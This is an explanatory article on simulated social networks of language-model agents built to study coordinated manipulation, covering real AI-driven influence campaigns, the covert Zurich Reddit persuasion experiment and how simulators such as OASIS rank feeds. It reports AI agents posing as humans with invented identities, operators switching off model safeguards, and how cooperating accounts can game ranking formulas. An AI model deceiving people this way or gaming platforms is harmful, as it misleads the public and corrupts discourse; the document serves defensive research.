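# Simulated social networks of language-model agents for studying coordinated manipulation

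## What these simulations imitate and how they run

A simulated social network of language-model agents is a private copy of a social media platform on which language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, run every account. Researchers create dozens to several thousand accounts, write a short biography for each, link them as followers of one another, and let them post, like, share and argue. Most accounts play ordinary members of the public. A few are also instructed, for instance, to win support for an election candidate without revealing that they are working together. No real voters see the posts. The researchers record what the coordinated accounts do, which other accounts see it, and whether those accounts' stated opinions change.

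The few accounts imitate an influence operation, an organised campaign that tries to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Hiding the source is more central to the definition than lying. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes this point about Iran in PolitiFact's *How Iran conducts influence operations*, where he describes the material as "biased and covertly placed" but seldom pure invention.

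Platforms use a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected. The definition in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) depends on the use of false identities. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes such networks for the deception, regardless of what they post. By its count, these networks have targeted at least 135 countries since it began publishing its takedowns.

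A social bot is an account run by software that posts and interacts with people. The software can be as simple as a script that reposts a slogan every hour. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next, given a persona, a memory and a view of its surroundings. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate units each behave in their own way and affect one another, while the researcher observes the overall result. Social scientists built such models long before language models existed, and simulated networks of language-model agents are the latest form.

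### One round of a simulation

A run proceeds in rounds. In each round an active account goes through five steps.

1. The platform software assembles a feed for the account, usually recent posts from the accounts it follows plus whatever a ranking rule adds.
2. The software puts this feed into a prompt, together with the persona (age, politics, interests, past posts) and extracts from the memory, a stored record of what the account saw and did earlier.
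3. The language model picks an action, such as liking, sharing, replying, following someone or doing nothing, and writes the text if the action needs any.
4. The platform carries the action out. A like counter rises, or a reply appears under a post, and the event goes into a log.
5. The next round begins, with feeds that now contain what the accounts have just done.

Suppose a campaign enters this loop through an operator, an account that carries out the campaign inside the simulation. The operator poses as a retired nurse and posts that the local hospital will close unless candidate A wins. In the next round, the post appears in the feed of a simulated user, an agent that plays an ordinary member of the network. This agent's persona is a 58-year-old bus driver, and its memory includes an earlier exchange about hospital waiting times. The model generates a worried reply. One round later,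 the reply spreads the nurse's post to the driver's followers, and the log records an exposure for each simulated user whose feed contained the post. The researchers wrote the personas and the instruction, but not the reply. To learn whether the campaign changed anything, they can run the same population again without the operators and compare the results.

### What language models changed

Older agent-based models of opinion often represent each agent as a single number. A common design, the bounded-confidence model, places each opinion x between 0 and 1 and lets an agent respond only to views close to its own. When agent i meets agent j and the distance between x_i and x_j is smaller than a threshold ε, agent i moves to x_i + μ(x_j − x_i), where μ sets how far it moves. Otherwise, x_i stays the same. A campaign consists of a few agents whose opinions stay fixed at 1. With ε = 0.25 and μ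 = 0.5, a user at 0.80 who meets one of these agents shifts to 0.90, while a user at 0.40 does not respond unless other users first bring that user's opinion close enough to 1.

Such a model takes little compute, and its assumptions are easy to read. But the campaign's message has no wording, so the model cannot show whether a personal story works better than a statistic, or how an operator answers somebody who accuses it of being fake. Language models replace the number with text, so operators can improvise, users can misunderstand or object, and researchers can change a persona or an instruction in plain English and see what follows.

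Language-model simulations need more computing than rule-based ones because each decision requires its own call to a model. They are also harder to interpret. In the formula, ε and μ set how readily people give way. In a language-model run, that readiness depends on the model's training and the phrasing of the prompt, and has no stated value to look up. When the bots win in a rule-based simulation, the result may only reflect its author's assumption about persuasion, while a language-model simulation can reflect an assumption that no one knowingly made.

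### The campaigns behind the simulations

The usual reference case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that in 2016 paid staff to pose as Americans online. It reached fewer people than its fame suggests. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite an analysis of its Twitter activity which found that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take the operation as an example of how relying on human staff makes a campaign more expensive, slows it down and limits how many things it can try, but they don't call it a plain failure, because it also aimed to spread distrust.

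Software had taken over some of that work by mid-2023, when Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, and his colleagues found a network of more than a thousand bots on Twitter (now X). They named it fox8, after one of the fake news sites it promoted. As Menczer recounts in Salon, the bots promoted cryptocurrency scams and talked with one another and with real users convincingly enough for the platform's recommendation algorithm to spread their posts. The researchers identified the bots because of sloppy programming, which had let some accounts post the standard refusals that ChatGPT returns when a request breaks its rules. Neither Botometer, the group's own bot detector, nor classifiers trained to recognise machine-written text could distinguish the accounts from those of people. Menczer suspects that more careful operators were active at the time and went unnoticed. That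 is plausible, since mistakes by fox8's operators exposed the network, but the discovery doesn't show how many others there were.

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported campaigns in which agents did much more of the work. According to the version in The Indian Express, *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, in most cases after switching off the safeguards. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts by themselves on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The newspaper's sources, who were US officials and security researchers, traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and two others to private companies in Israel.

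The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes against the Republican Party. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identifies them as a network of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that Meta had removed in August, with about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Meta, however, describes human operators who created personas and used AI for some of the content, and does not mention agents. The claim that software ran almost the whole campaign therefore comes only from the officials and researchers who spoke to the newspaper. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) called engagement "meaningful but limited", and none of the operators' offers to collaborate with politicians and news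 outlets succeeded.

More is known about one of the Israeli cases because the company has discussed it publicly. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to post both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek calls this defensive research into how people might misuse weakly protected models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, he said that the firm bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents generated little engagement. ynet's *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* reports his statement that the model itself chose the subjects and wrote the texts. It also includes Meta's statement that its automated systems had removed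 most of the accounts.

Meta separately describes an influence-for-hire business in Israel with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Many of these accounts used a commercial AI service to write relevant comments under the network's main pages and increase the pages' reach. The Times of Israel attributes this campaign to the second company, whereas ynet's wording suggests it was IntelEye's. There is very little information on China. According to Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل*, US officials said China had tested the same methods.

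### Whether these were AI swarms

Researchers have a stricter term for what many of them fear. In the article on malicious AI swarms, which the journal Science carried as a policy forum in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues define such a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- it maintains persistent identities and memory;
- it coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
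- it adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply;
- it operates with minimal human oversight;
- it can deploy across platforms.

Older coordinated campaigns amplify a message by repeating it on a schedule set by hand. A swarm would let each account speak differently, keep the overall story consistent, and change tactics when something fails. Much of the forum's argument about harm is openly conditional and concerns what such systems could do on platforms that reward engagement.

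Some weeks after the New York Times report, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. This is not a sceptic's dismissal, since two of the people who worked on the paper also wrote the Science forum, including Daniel Thilo Schroeder, who is first author on both. The finding is consistent with the newspaper's report if autonomy is treated as a matter of degree.

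The October paper ranks AI-enabled campaigns in four levels. At the first level, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. The second consists of coordinated synthetic personas, which are accounts with distinct identities that people still largely direct. The third consists of adaptive campaigns, in which agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision. The fourth, which Schroeder and colleagues treat as speculative, consists of swarms that revise their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

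Meta's description of the Iranian network fits the level of coordinated personas. The version officials gave the New York Times would place it higher, perhaps among the adaptive campaigns. IntelEye's agents chose their own topics, but people had bought the accounts and started the experiment, and choosing topics alone is not a strategy that changes with results. Officials and researchers called the campaigns "relatively crude", according to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). A thousand working accounts, many of them caught by a platform's automatic filters, is also some way short of "at scale". Agents may therefore have run most steps of a campaign in 2026, but no one has shown a full swarm in operation.

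Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Menczer, who also co-wrote the Science forum, writes in Salon that swarm tactics are already in use. fox8 supports that claim only if talking bots that boost one another count as a swarm, even when they don't learn and plan together. The October paper predicts that mixed operations will come first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and credible accounts while models supply volume. It also describes experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware produced short political messages in the voice of a given persona, though nobody has tested these in a real coordinated campaign.

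Full swarms of language-model agents are still mainly experimental, so simulation is one of the few ways researchers can watch one at work. Simulations can show whether the agents divide up work, copy each other's successful posts or keep to a common story without a human directing them. Researchers can observe this behavior directly because the simulated operators are language-model agents, as they would be in a real campaign, even if the platform around them is artificial.

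The other question is whether simulated users can stand in for people. The Internet Research Agency showed a great deal of content to a small group of Americans, with no measurable effect on their opinions. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that whether campaigns using generative AI change opinions is still an open question. When a simulated electorate shifts towards the operators' candidate, only the output of a language model playing voters has changed. Researchers need data from human beings to tell whether real voters would have shifted too.

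## Why researchers simulate manipulation instead of testing it on real users

The most direct way to collect data on manipulation is to release persuasive agents among people who do not know about them. A team linked to the University of Zurich did this on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. Its accounts had no common political target, since each argued against whatever opinion a user had posted, but they were secretly automated and built to persuade.

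### The Zurich experiment

The team chose r/changemyview, a forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the forum had 3.8 million members. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the 34 accounts worked. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model ranked them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. The team running the accounts compared three kinds of reply: some used only the post, some also used a profile of its author, and the rest came from a model the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, while the archive that Reddit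 later allowed the moderators to release holds 1,532, spread over 1,515 threads.

To build the profiles, a separate model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

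The accounts also used invented identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive and found that 42.9 percent of the comments contained a first-person claim to some identity. They checked a sample of 100 of these labels by hand and saw no systematic errors.

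An ethics committee reviewed this project, but its advice was not binding and it may not have seen the final design. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher then employed at the university submitted the project in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one with bots. The faculty's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators add that the committee reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised and specially trained replies without consulting it again. The university says that the lead researcher had left in September, before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers.

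The team wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators filed a complaint and told the forum on 26 April. By then the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress, and said it had no legal power to stop publication. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers, who have never given their names publicly, then apologised and decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also permanently stopped using the data. The draft paper went offline, and no peer-reviewed version exists.

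Facebook had faced a similar dispute in 2014 over a study in which it covertly altered thousands of news feeds to test whether friends' positive or negative posts affected users' moods. As Swissinfo recounts, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the study. Facebook defended its purpose but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way. The Zurich team went further than Facebook by adding fictitious people to a forum that had banned them, whereas Facebook only changed which of their real friends' posts users saw on its own platform.

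### The ethical argument

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments that test manipulation on real users with medical challenge trials, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines or drugs. The volunteers know the danger, doctors monitor them, and isolation keeps the pathogen from spreading. A covert experiment on a public forum lacks most of these protections.

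Consent is the obvious gap. Nobody can agree to talk to a bot while believing that the bot is a person. Public posts also reach whoever happens to read them, so researchers cannot even list the people they would have to ask. American federal rules let an ethics board waive consent under four conditions:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver does not damage participants' rights and welfare;
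- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- participants receive further relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

These rules did not bind a Swiss team, but they show what the researchers and the forum's moderators disagreed about. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators answered that OpenAI had recently tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. That answer is only partly convincing, because an offline test cannot show how a poster responds in a live exchange. The two sides also disagreed sharply about risk. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the project one of the worst violations of research ethics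 she had seen.

Deception alone does not make a study unethical. The misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene argue, in work cited by Swissinfo, that some experiments would be impossible if participants knew the subject, because suspicion changes how people behave. They would still tell people that they are taking part in research and ask permission to use their data. The Zurich team hid both the subject of the research and its existence. In its defence, the team read every comment to check for harm and maintained, in a statement quoted in a press account in the AI Incident Database, that none advocated harmful positions. That defence covers the positions taken in the comments but not the false testimony used to support them.

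Bystanders are harder to protect than participants. Many people read a thread without replying. An account that falsely claims to belong to an abuse survivor also misrepresents real survivors. The forum, too, depends on members believing they are talking to people. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, doubts that the forum can serve its purpose once members lose that belief.

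The size of such harms is uncertain. Sen and colleagues describe a survey experiment by Clifford and Sullivan that measured the effect of mere exposure to conspiracy theories. Belief rose by 3 percent after people answered questions about the theories, mainly when they could only agree or disagree. The effect mostly disappeared when each question also offered an alternative explanation. The increase was small and easy to remedy, but the remedy requires a researcher who controls what people see.

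On an open platform, researchers also can't debrief everyone they deceived. They normally end a deceptive study by explaining what they hid and correcting any false beliefs they caused. To do this, the Zurich team would have had to find everyone who had read its comments, including visitors without an account. Instead, the moderators informed the forum about six weeks after the team had written to them. Their post reached only those who came back and read it, so someone who believed the trauma counsellor in December may still believe her.

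These objections rule out covert intervention, but not all research on live communities. The r/changemyview moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The strongest counterargument is that real operators don't ask permission, so defenders who refuse to experiment learn more slowly than attackers. But the Zurich data would have been a weak source of such knowledge. Forum members questioned whether the team could verify that the accounts replying to its bots belonged to people. A delta also records only what a poster conceded that day, so it can't show what they believed a month later. The comments do show how the agents behaved, but researchers could also have learned that in a simulation.

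### The practical argument

Researchers who rule out covert experiments can instead study real campaigns, but platforms have made this harder. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Even with full access to a platform's data, researchers would still lack a reliable record of which accounts are coordinated. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service that still allows such downloads, but the data does not identify which channels work together. Researchers who test detection methods therefore tend to rely on lists of accounts that a platform has removed or suspended. These lists are incomplete and favour the kinds of activity the platform can already detect, so a method can score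 well on them and still miss every campaign that the platform missed.

In a simulation, researchers know every member of the campaign because they created the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis get the same certainty by inserting artificial campaigns into their stored copy of real messages, where no subscriber sees them. The surrounding messages come from real people, but no channel can react to the planted messages by forwarding or disputing them.

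### Transfer and misuse

A simulation can replace a field experiment only if its results hold for people. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) simulated an election on the open-source platform Mastodon. They consider large field studies of manipulation ethically and logistically impractical, but still want real-world evidence alongside simulations.

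Simulators also carry a risk, because attackers can use them to rehearse. Puelma Touzel and colleagues reply that attackers can already try any strategy on real people, while defenders cannot, so a sandbox mostly helps the defenders. This argument is persuasive for state-backed groups with money and a live audience, but less so for small groups. An operator whose attempt fails on a real platform can lose its accounts, whereas a failed attempt in a private simulation uses only computing time. Puelma Touzel and colleagues paid about ten dollars for a simulated day with 20 agents.

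Low realism offers only partial protection against misuse. If simulated users respond unlike people, an attacker learns little about which message will persuade voters. But the software that lets operators share tasks and keep their stories consistent may work just as well outside the simulation.

Release practices differ accordingly. Puelma Touzel and colleagues published their code and printed prompts in an appendix, but their election takes place in an invented town, Storhampton, so the campaign spreads no falsehoods about real candidates. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, whose data concern the fighting in Gaza and between Israel and Iran, released code, results and data but not the message texts. The Zurich material is in some ways the most open, since Jaidka and Ahmed offer their dataset of the covert comments for download and anyone can read the profiling prompt on a news site.

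A stricter policy would keep both prompts and campaign texts private and allow only fictional narratives. But without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether a detector caught a skilful campaign or a clumsy one. An invented town also lacks the long-standing loyalties that may stop a campaign in a real one. Hiding persona prompts achieves little, because a competent operator can write them unaided. Hiding messages already tuned to evade a particular detector is more useful, because they would save an attacker real work.

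### Designs that involve people openly

One alternative is a mock platform where consenting people meet bots. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment of this kind with 36 human participants and 30 bot accounts, created by running ten personas on each of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. People and bots produced 24 discussion threads over three rounds. The participants did not know which accounts were bots or how many there were, and they judged the other accounts correctly 42 percent of the time. Radivojevic and colleagues then showed excerpts to 1,095 new people, who could read but not reply, and they were also right 42 percent of the time.

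This design can show whether people recognise bots and which clues they rely on. It is of little use for studying persuasion, because the human participants also played personas, written in the same manner as the bots' instructions, and so were not defending their own opinions. The role-playing may also have made the humans harder to distinguish from the bots. Bots made up 30 of the 66 accounts, and the results may not hold on platforms where bots are rare.

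Researchers could adapt the platform so that people take part as themselves and agents fill the rest of the network. They could then test whether a person's opinion shifts when many accounts around them appear to agree, and repeat the test with the same artificial crowd. This setup could not show how a campaign spreads through a human population, because agents would still run most of the accounts passing messages on.

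Conversations between one person and one model leave out the network, but they measure a change in a real person's belief. They also show how much deception is possible with consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) talked to an agent with a concealed incentive, which the researchers revealed in a full debriefing. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone exposed to the potentially false claims received a correction before leaving. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some participants that a chatbot was human,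 but recruited only people who had agreed in advance to deceptive studies. Such volunteers may be more alert than someone scrolling through a feed, and a single conversation cannot reproduce the effect of dozens of accounts that seem to agree independently.

Researchers who observe real campaigns avoid the artificial setting and can see what operators post, when they post it and who shares it, as far as they can identify the people involved. Observation also raises ethical questions, even when researchers don't intervene. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that one team had ethical approval for a study of public Reddit posts but still retracted its paper because the work had distressed the community. Observation alone also can't establish what a campaign changed, because researchers never see the same users on the same platform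 without it.

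## How the platform and its simulated users are built

The designer of a simulated network has to supply a population, the ties between its members, a feed and a clock. Each choice can help or hinder a campaign before any operator has posted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, describe a system on which later manipulation studies run. OASIS is open-source software that imitates X or Reddit with up to one million agents, and it has five components:

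- an environment server, in effect a database, stores users, posts, comments, follows and a trace of every action;
- a recommendation system selects the posts each agent sees;
- an agent module holds each agent's memory and the list of actions open to it;
- a time engine decides which agents wake up and when;
- an inference service spreads the agents' requests to the language model across many graphics processors.

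Two smaller systems are designed differently. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform modelled on X, Mastodon and Bluesky. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) is built to compare ways of fact-checking posts.

### The population

A designer can invent the users, draw them from surveys or census figures, or copy them from real accounts. Yang and colleagues copied real accounts to test how rumours spread on X. They took 198 real cases of a post spreading, each involving 100 to 700 accounts, and retrieved the accounts' profiles, follow lists and earlier posts. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to condense the profiles and posts into short character descriptions.

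Copying a million accounts is impractical, so for larger populations researchers draw age, personality type, profession and interests from published statistics, and a language model writes a life story to fit them. To save effort, they draw each trait independently of the others. The population then has about the right number of old people and of farmers, but not necessarily of old farmers. Influence operations often target such combinations, and independent draws can make the target group much larger or smaller than in reality.

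For MOSAIC, Liu and colleagues surveyed 204 people about their backgrounds, values and habits and turned each person's answers into one persona. Their software can also generate synthetic personas from 23 multiple-choice questions. It makes some answers depend on others, such as language on ethnicity, but it draws age from a bell curve centred on 35 and cut off at 18 and 60. The synthetic population would therefore include almost no pensioners, which would be a limitation when studying a campaign about pensions.

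Rossetti and colleagues demonstrated Y Social with invented users, each randomly assigned one of nine political leanings, so anarchists were about as common as Democrats. They wanted only to show what data the platform produces. In a manipulation study that kept this setting, a fringe message would have far more natural supporters than it has in most electorates.

Designers can also change a population after the run. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) started with 15,000 agents whose age, gender and education came from real distributions, then excluded the 1,165 that took no action in 20 steps. This exclusion would be a problem in a manipulation study, because users who read silently still see the campaign and may change their minds. Leaving them out would make the audience look more responsive than it was.

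### The follow network

MOSAIC uses the Barabási–Albert model, in which each new account tends to link to accounts that already have many links. Unlike a random network, where every tie is equally likely, the resulting network has a few hubs and many poorly connected users. An operator who persuades a hub to share one post can reach much of such a network.

OASIS builds its largest populations around 196 real users with many followers. Each generated agent draws two topics of interest and follows, with a fixed probability, each of these core users who matches one of the topics. Yang and colleagues give this probability as 0.2 in their main text and 0.1 in an appendix. The higher value would give each core user about twice as many generated followers, which matters a great deal if a campaign passes through one of them. In the smaller rumour tests, they used the accounts' actual follow lists,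 which preserve real clusters but require data that platforms now seldom release.

Ties can also link similar users. Y Social suggests new accounts to follow, and a designer can bias the suggestions towards users with the same political leaning. This bias determines in advance much of the separation between political camps. If a campaign then stays inside one camp, that result is partly due to the designer's choice.

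Networks may also change during a run. After reacting to a post, a Y Social agent decides whether to follow or unfollow the author, and agents in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) also follow and unfollow others. Under these rules, operators can gain followers beyond those the designer gave them, which they can't do in a fixed network.

### The feed

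OASIS's version of X mixes posts from followed accounts, ranked by likes, with posts from strangers. A stranger's post receives a score for each user:

Score = R × F × S

R = ln((271.8 − age) / 100)

F = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1))

R measures how recent a post is, falling from 1 for a new post to 0 when its age reaches 171.8 on the simulator's clock. F rises with the author's follower count, but it stays at 1 up to 999 followers and reaches only 2 at a million. S measures how closely the post's text resembles the user's profile and recent posts, using a language model trained on seven billion tweets. A new fake account therefore has no disadvantage in F against other small accounts, and its posts score higher if they cover topics the target already writes about.

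When Yang and colleagues removed the recommendation system, most posts stopped spreading early, typically after one popular account had broadcast them. Posts in some fan communities still spread because their members already followed one another closely. The same campaign could therefore succeed or fail depending on whether the designer included recommendations.

The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score":

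h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Going from one net like to ten adds one point to a post's score, the same as posting it 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later. Ten cooperating accounts can therefore keep a post level with a rival that appeared half a day later and has one like. They can also push a rival down the ranking. Once its dislikes outnumber its likes, the time term turns negative and the post drops below every post with more likes than dislikes.

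MOSAIC orders posts mainly by recency and reserves places for posts from followed accounts. It doesn't count likes directly, so an operator would gain little by buying them, but posting often and collecting followers would help. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026), users see only what the accounts they follow write, so operators depend even more on their place in the network. Y Social allows a different feed rule for each agent, so a researcher can give half the population a newest-first feed and the other half a popularity feed, then compare how the same campaign fares in each.

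### Memory and the menu of actions

An OASIS agent's memory holds the posts it has seen, with their like and comment counts, and its own past actions with the reasons it gave. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of malicious agents built on OASIS, criticises the standard agents as short-sighted because they reflect little on the long term and learn little from feedback. In the study of prosocial interventions, memory covers at most the five most recent steps. A simulated user who saw a false claim in step 1 therefore has no record of it in step 7 and would read it again as if for the first time. This would make a campaign that works by repetition look weaker than it is. A longer memory avoids this problem but lengthens every prompt, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.

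The available actions determine how simulated users can respond to a campaign. OASIS offers 21 actions, including posting, commenting, muting, searching and doing nothing, and each experiment uses a selection. In the rumour tests, agents could only like, repost, follow or do nothing, so they could not contradict a rumour in public. MOSAIC lets agents flag misinformation, and in one analysis flags made up about a quarter of 4,584 logged actions. If moderators remove what users flag, including or omitting the flag option may affect a campaign more than anything its operators write.

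Y Social takes the unusual approach of listing the possible actions in a prompt and asking the language model to "select a word randomly". Rossetti and colleagues wanted to leave the choice to the agent, whereas older simulators draw actions from set probabilities, which fix the expected number of posts or replies. But a language model picks its "random" word with no stated probabilities, so the balance between posting, replying and sharing may depend on which model the designer uses.

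### The clock and who acts when

One step in OASIS represents three minutes. The time engine activates each agent with a probability set separately for each hour of the day. For agents copied from real accounts, these probabilities come from the user's posting history. Y Social advances by the hour, takes the share of active users from Bluesky data, and activates that share of its agents at random. This gives its population a realistic daily rhythm, but every agent is equally likely to be active, whereas OASIS can include both heavy users and people who rarely log in.

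*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) keeps an agent's chance of waking at 1 percent per three-minute step in every condition, so differences between conditions cannot come from different activity levels. The mobilization study lets each agent state when it will next log in and adds a random shift to that time.

In a manipulation study, the schedule also determines the operators' share of all activity. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users each have a 1 percent chance of acting in a step, while 10 operators act every time. About half of all actions then come from 1 percent of the accounts. If the campaign succeeds, it may be mostly because the operators are so active, not because of what their messages say.

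Agents often ignore instructions about how rarely to act, which is a problem for the simpler design of waking every agent and writing into its persona that the user shares one post in fifty. The OASIS prompt includes the instruction that most of the time a user doesn't feel like reacting and should choose to do nothing. Yet when Yang and colleagues woke every agent at every step, the agents acted so often that posts no longer spread as they had on the real platform. In the MOSAIC analysis, agents chose "ignore" in only 9 of the 4,584 logged actions, although the log may miss posts they passed over.

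Changing the model also changes how often agents like, comment on and share posts. In MOSAIC's runs without fact-checking, DeepSeek-V3 agents gave 378 true news posts 2,478 likes and 3,968 comments but shared them 14 times. GPT-4o agents gave 450 true posts 69 likes and 193 comments, and shared them 84 times. The choice of model would therefore matter a great deal to a simulated campaign that depends on sharing. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments gave agents a numerical rate and checked whether they kept to it, but it is strong enough to treat prompts as a poor way to control activity.

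Designers may therefore have to set the rates of agents' actions from data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which recreates a technology forum on the Reddit-like site Voat, assigns each action a weight in advance and offers active agents a few actions drawn at random according to those weights. This can reproduce the forum's ratio of comments to posts, but the total number of comments is harder to control because replies attract further replies. The weights for reading and searching remain guesses, since the forum's data do not show who read without writing. This matters for studies of manipulation because most users would encounter a campaign by reading. TeleTwin, the stored copy of Telegram channels, avoids part of the problem by taking its ordinary traffic from real messages.

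### One step for one user

This example is invented but uses the rules and format of OASIS. It is early evening, and a 58-year-old bus driver has a 30 percent chance of waking in this step. The time engine draws a random number, and he wakes. The recommendation system has already stored a list of high-ranking posts for him, and the server picks four from it.

| Post | Author | Why it ranks |
|---|---|---|
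| 1. Roadworks on route 9 | Colleague he follows | 14 likes |
| 2. Football result | Local club he follows | 6 likes |
| 3. "Our hospital will close unless A wins" | Operator posing as a retired nurse, a stranger with 40 followers | Age 10, similarity 0.60: 0.96 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.58 |
| 4. Report on hospital budgets | National newspaper, a stranger with a million followers | Age 100, similarity 0.45: 0.54 × 2 × 0.45 = 0.49 |

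The operator outranks the newspaper because its post is newer and closer to what the driver writes about, which includes hospital waiting times.

The software now assembles the prompt. It opens by telling the model that it is a user of the platform who will see some posts and must choose actions. A list of permitted actions follows, each with the information it requires, such as a post's number. Next comes the driver's self-description, with an instruction to act consistently with it. The last part prescribes the format of the answer. The four posts and the driver's memory go in as well, and the model returns a reason and one or more actions:

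```
{
  "reason": "We wait months for appointments as it is. People should see this.",
  "functions": [
    {"name": "repost", "arguments": {"post_id": 3}},
    {"name": "create_comment", "arguments": {
      "post_id": 3,
      "content": "Is this confirmed? We can't lose that hospital."}}
  ]
}
```

Once the server has stored both actions, users who follow the driver but not the nurse can receive the post through him. Posts from followed accounts compete on likes, and this one has few, so a second operator could help by liking it. For users who follow neither of them, the post's score stays the same, because the formula for strangers' posts ignores likes and reposts. The driver's recent activity now includes the hospital, so posts on that subject, including any the operators have prepared, will score higher in his own feed the next time he wakes.

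### Scale, depth and cost

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. The number of model calls per step is roughly the number of agents, times the chance that each one wakes, times the calls each waking agent needs.

OASIS can simulate a million users mainly because each has a low chance of being activated at any step. In its largest run, that probability was 0.1 for the 196 core users and 0.01 for the million ordinary users. About 10,000 agents were therefore active in each of the 60 steps, which made about 600,000 activations in total, compared with 60 million if every agent had been active at every step. Yang and colleagues also used a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and let agents send requests without waiting for one another.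 The run still took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors.

The simulation covered only three hours of platform time. With a 0.01 probability of waking at each of 60 steps, about 55 percent of the ordinary users would be expected never to wake. The million agents are therefore a very large potential audience, most of whom do nothing or act once or twice. A few hundred agents that wake often would be more useful for studying whether repeated contact changes someone's mind.

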